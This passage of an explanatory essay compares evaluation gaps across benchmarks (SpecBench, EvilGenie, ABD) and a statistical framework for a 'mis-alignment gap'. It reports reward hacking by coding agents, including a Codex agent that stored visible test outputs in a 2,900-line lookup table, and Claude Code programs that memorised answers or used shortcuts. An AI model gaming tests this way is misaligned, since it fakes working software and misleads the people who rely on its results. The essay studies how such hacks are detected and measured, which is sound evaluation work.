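*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that check one feature at a time, and hidden tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. A reference program passes both sets, so a program that meets the whole specification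 has a gap of zero.

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did much worse on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden test results was larger. The gap was smaller for the most capable models, but not zero. It also tended to grow with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although results varied a lot (R² = 0.21).

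The largest gaps came from programs that had memorised the visible tests. When asked to write a C compiler, an agent running on OpenAI's Codex precomputed the correct output of every visible test program and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up its input in the table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score.

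Such exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the parts did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not think this agent cheated on purpose, but they call the whole difference between the two pass rates a "reward hacking gap". The name is too strong, because combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an agent that tried honestly and fell short would also have a positive gap.

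The researchers tested whether the agents had only lacked the right signal by adding combined tests to the visible set. If that were the only problem, the gap should have shrunk. On the database task it fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several tasks it hardly changed. So on some tasks the gap mostly measures what the agents could not do.

#### How the hidden tests decide the gap

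Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developer had relied on the GCC torture suite, which contains more than 900 valid C programs, and the compiler passed all of them. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all the failures came from 61 hidden tests with invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The compiler should have rejected these programs but accepted many of them.

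Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the torture suite, so they were not hidden from this compiler's developer. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 99 of the other 149, or 66%, and the gap on those is about 31 points. The compiler handled over 97% of the valid combined-feature programs correctly, so the gap would have been less than a point if the hidden tests had included only valid programs. The same compiler can therefore have a gap of about 1, 14.5 or 31 points, depending on which hidden tests the evaluator includes.

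#### Hacks that pass the hidden tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses 154 hard programming contest problems, with hidden tests of the same kind as the visible ones. For each problem, the researchers hid a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, and gave the rest to agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agents could read and edit the test files, so cheating was easy.

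On the 145 problems with clear specifications, no program that had stored the answers to visible tests passed all the hidden ones. But three of Claude Code's programs passed every test with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. Such a shortcut might handle small inputs correctly and always answer 0 for large ones. Hidden tests sampled at random from the same cases as the visible ones are a weak check on such programs. A shortcut that is right on 95% of the cases passes ten hidden tests about 60% of the time.

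The other nine problems had ambiguous specifications or faulty tests. On these, each of the three agents produced one reward-hacked solution that passed all the hidden tests.

Hidden tests also flagged honest programs. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were hacks, three were shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Two of Claude Code's three stored-answer programs on the clear problems also failed some of the visible tests, so a search for programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones would have missed them. Gabor and colleagues found that asking another language model to read the code worked better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case, although the researchers only spot-checked the programs that none of their methods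 had flagged.

### A small gap among the answers that survive

A gap can also look small because the average leaves out the worst failures. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests language models on a logic task. The model receives several small "worlds", each with about ten objects and some relations between them, and a general rule that some objects break. It has to write one formula that picks out the exceptions, and the formula is valid if the rule holds for all the other objects in every world. Valid formulas are scored by how many exceptions they mark per world above a calculated minimum, and fewer is better.

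Batzoglou then applied each formula to new worlds from the same generator. The table shows the results for four models. The increase in cost is calculated only for formulas that were valid on both sets of worlds.

| Model | Valid on the original worlds | Valid on the new worlds | Increase in cost | Average formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.56 | 65.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 0.94 | 11.0 |
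| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 0.96 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 0.97 | 14.7 |

GPT-5.4 had the smallest average increase in cost of the eleven models, so by that measure it generalised best. But only 28.5% of its formulas that were valid on the original worlds were also valid on the new ones, and the average excluded the rest. Its formulas were several times as long as those of the other models, which suggests that many of them dealt with the original worlds case by case and so failed on new ones.

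Scoring every formula 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not includes the failures. By that measure GPT-5.4's gap is about 60 points and Grok 4.1 Fast's is 13, which reverses the ranking. These figures are not exactly generalisation gaps either, because Batzoglou selected the original worlds, but not the new ones, to defeat simple wrong formulas. The new worlds are therefore somewhat easier, so the drops in validity probably understate how closely the formulas fitted the original worlds.

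### A gap over requirements

SpecBench measures one program against a fixed list of hidden tests. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) treats the requirements themselves as a random sample, so that statistical theory applies. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do this because a single training objective rarely captures everything people want. For example, a driving system that learns to imitate human drivers can improve its average score on ordinary roads while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards.

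They describe what people want as a distribution T over requirements. Each requirement t consists of a loss, a distribution of examples and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable loss. One requirement might limit the error in ordinary traffic and another the rate of collisions in dangerous situations. Write r(t) for a model's expected loss on requirement t, with losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. The violation is

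v(t) = ( r(t) − τ )² if r(t) is above τ, and 0 otherwise

Doing better than the threshold earns nothing, so good results on ordinary roads can't make up for collisions. The **mis-alignment gap** is

G = average of v(t) over T − average of v(t) over the training requirements

This is the true gap from the first section, with requirements in place of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that a small G certifies nothing unless the violations on the training requirements are also small.

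Their simple estimator works in four steps, for a model that is fixed in advance:

1. Draw N new requirements from T and k new examples for each.
2. Calculate the model's average loss on each requirement, and from it the violation. Average the N violations.
3. Repeat this with N random draws from the training requirements, using new examples.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

The result is within ε of G with probability at least 1 − δ if

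N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

Each of the two averages may be off by ε/2. Hoeffding's inequality for N requirements accounts for half of this, and the other half covers a bias from using only k examples per requirement. If a model's loss is exactly at the threshold, its true violation is zero, but its average loss in a small sample will sometimes be above the threshold. The estimated violation is the square of this excess, so it is positive on average. The bias is at most 1/(4k).

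For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples each. The training side needs another 35,060 examples but no new requirements, for a total of 70,120 examples. Testing more examples of the same requirements can't replace new requirements, just as Bledsoe could not have measured how well the machine read other people's handwriting by testing more characters from the same ten writers.

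An error of 0.1 is also larger than it seems, because the violations are squared. A model that exceeds the threshold of every requirement by 0.3 has an average squared violation of 0.09, so the estimate can't reliably distinguish it from a model that meets them all. Reducing the error, ε, to 0.01 would take about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give an estimator whose total number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With the constants in their proof, it would need about 4 million examples for ε = 0.1, so the simple method needs far fewer examples at that precision.

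A yes-or-no test needs even fewer examples, 2,100 in total. The tester draws 60 requirements, tests the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement. A model whose true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of requirements will pass with a probability of at most 5%. But the test can reject good models, because a model whose true loss on a requirement is exactly at the threshold will fail that requirement about half the time.

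#### Where the requirements come from

These guarantees are all about T, and nobody has a distribution of what people want. Someone has to write a program, or instruct a language model, to generate requirements, and the estimate then describes that generator's output. In the C compiler example, a generator that produced only valid programs would never test whether the compiler rejects invalid ones, even after a million draws. The estimated gap would be accurate for that generator but would miss the defect.

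Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If a generator mostly rewords the same 50 ideas, 3,506 draws from it are still independent, so the theorem holds. But the draws test little beyond those 50 ideas, so the number of requirements makes the test look much broader than it is.

The weights are a matter of judgement. Suppose one requirement in 10,000 concerns a disaster, such as deleting a customer's records. A sample of 3,506 requirements has about a 30% chance of including it. Always violating it adds at most 0.0001 to the average violation, far below the error of any practical estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's framework lets the evaluator give such a requirement more weight, but the data don't determine how much more.

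They suggest using an AI agent to propose requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that the generator and the model it tests could share blind spots. This is a serious worry if both were trained on similar data, because the generator is unlikely to propose situations that neither handles well. A generator that adapts to the model's failures may find better requirements, but its draws no longer come from one fixed distribution, so the theorems do not apply.

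*The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives a general account of this difficulty. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a benchmark score can estimate expected error. A broader claim, such as that a model can classify images or does what people want, also needs assumptions about how well the benchmark represents the task, and more data from the same benchmark cannot establish those. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests, where a precise score does not show that the questions measure intelligence.

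Random sampling can make the sampling assumption true for a written list, as it can for a hospital's stored scans. Suppose a company has 20,000 rules for its customer service agent. It picks 2,000 at random for training and later draws 3,506 at random from the other 18,000 for testing. The test then estimates how well the agent follows all 18,000, whoever wrote them and however odd they are. If the company corrects the agent after seeing which rules it broke, those rules become training data, and the next estimate needs a new draw. Rules that nobody wrote down have to come from elsewhere, such as stress tests or records of failures in use.
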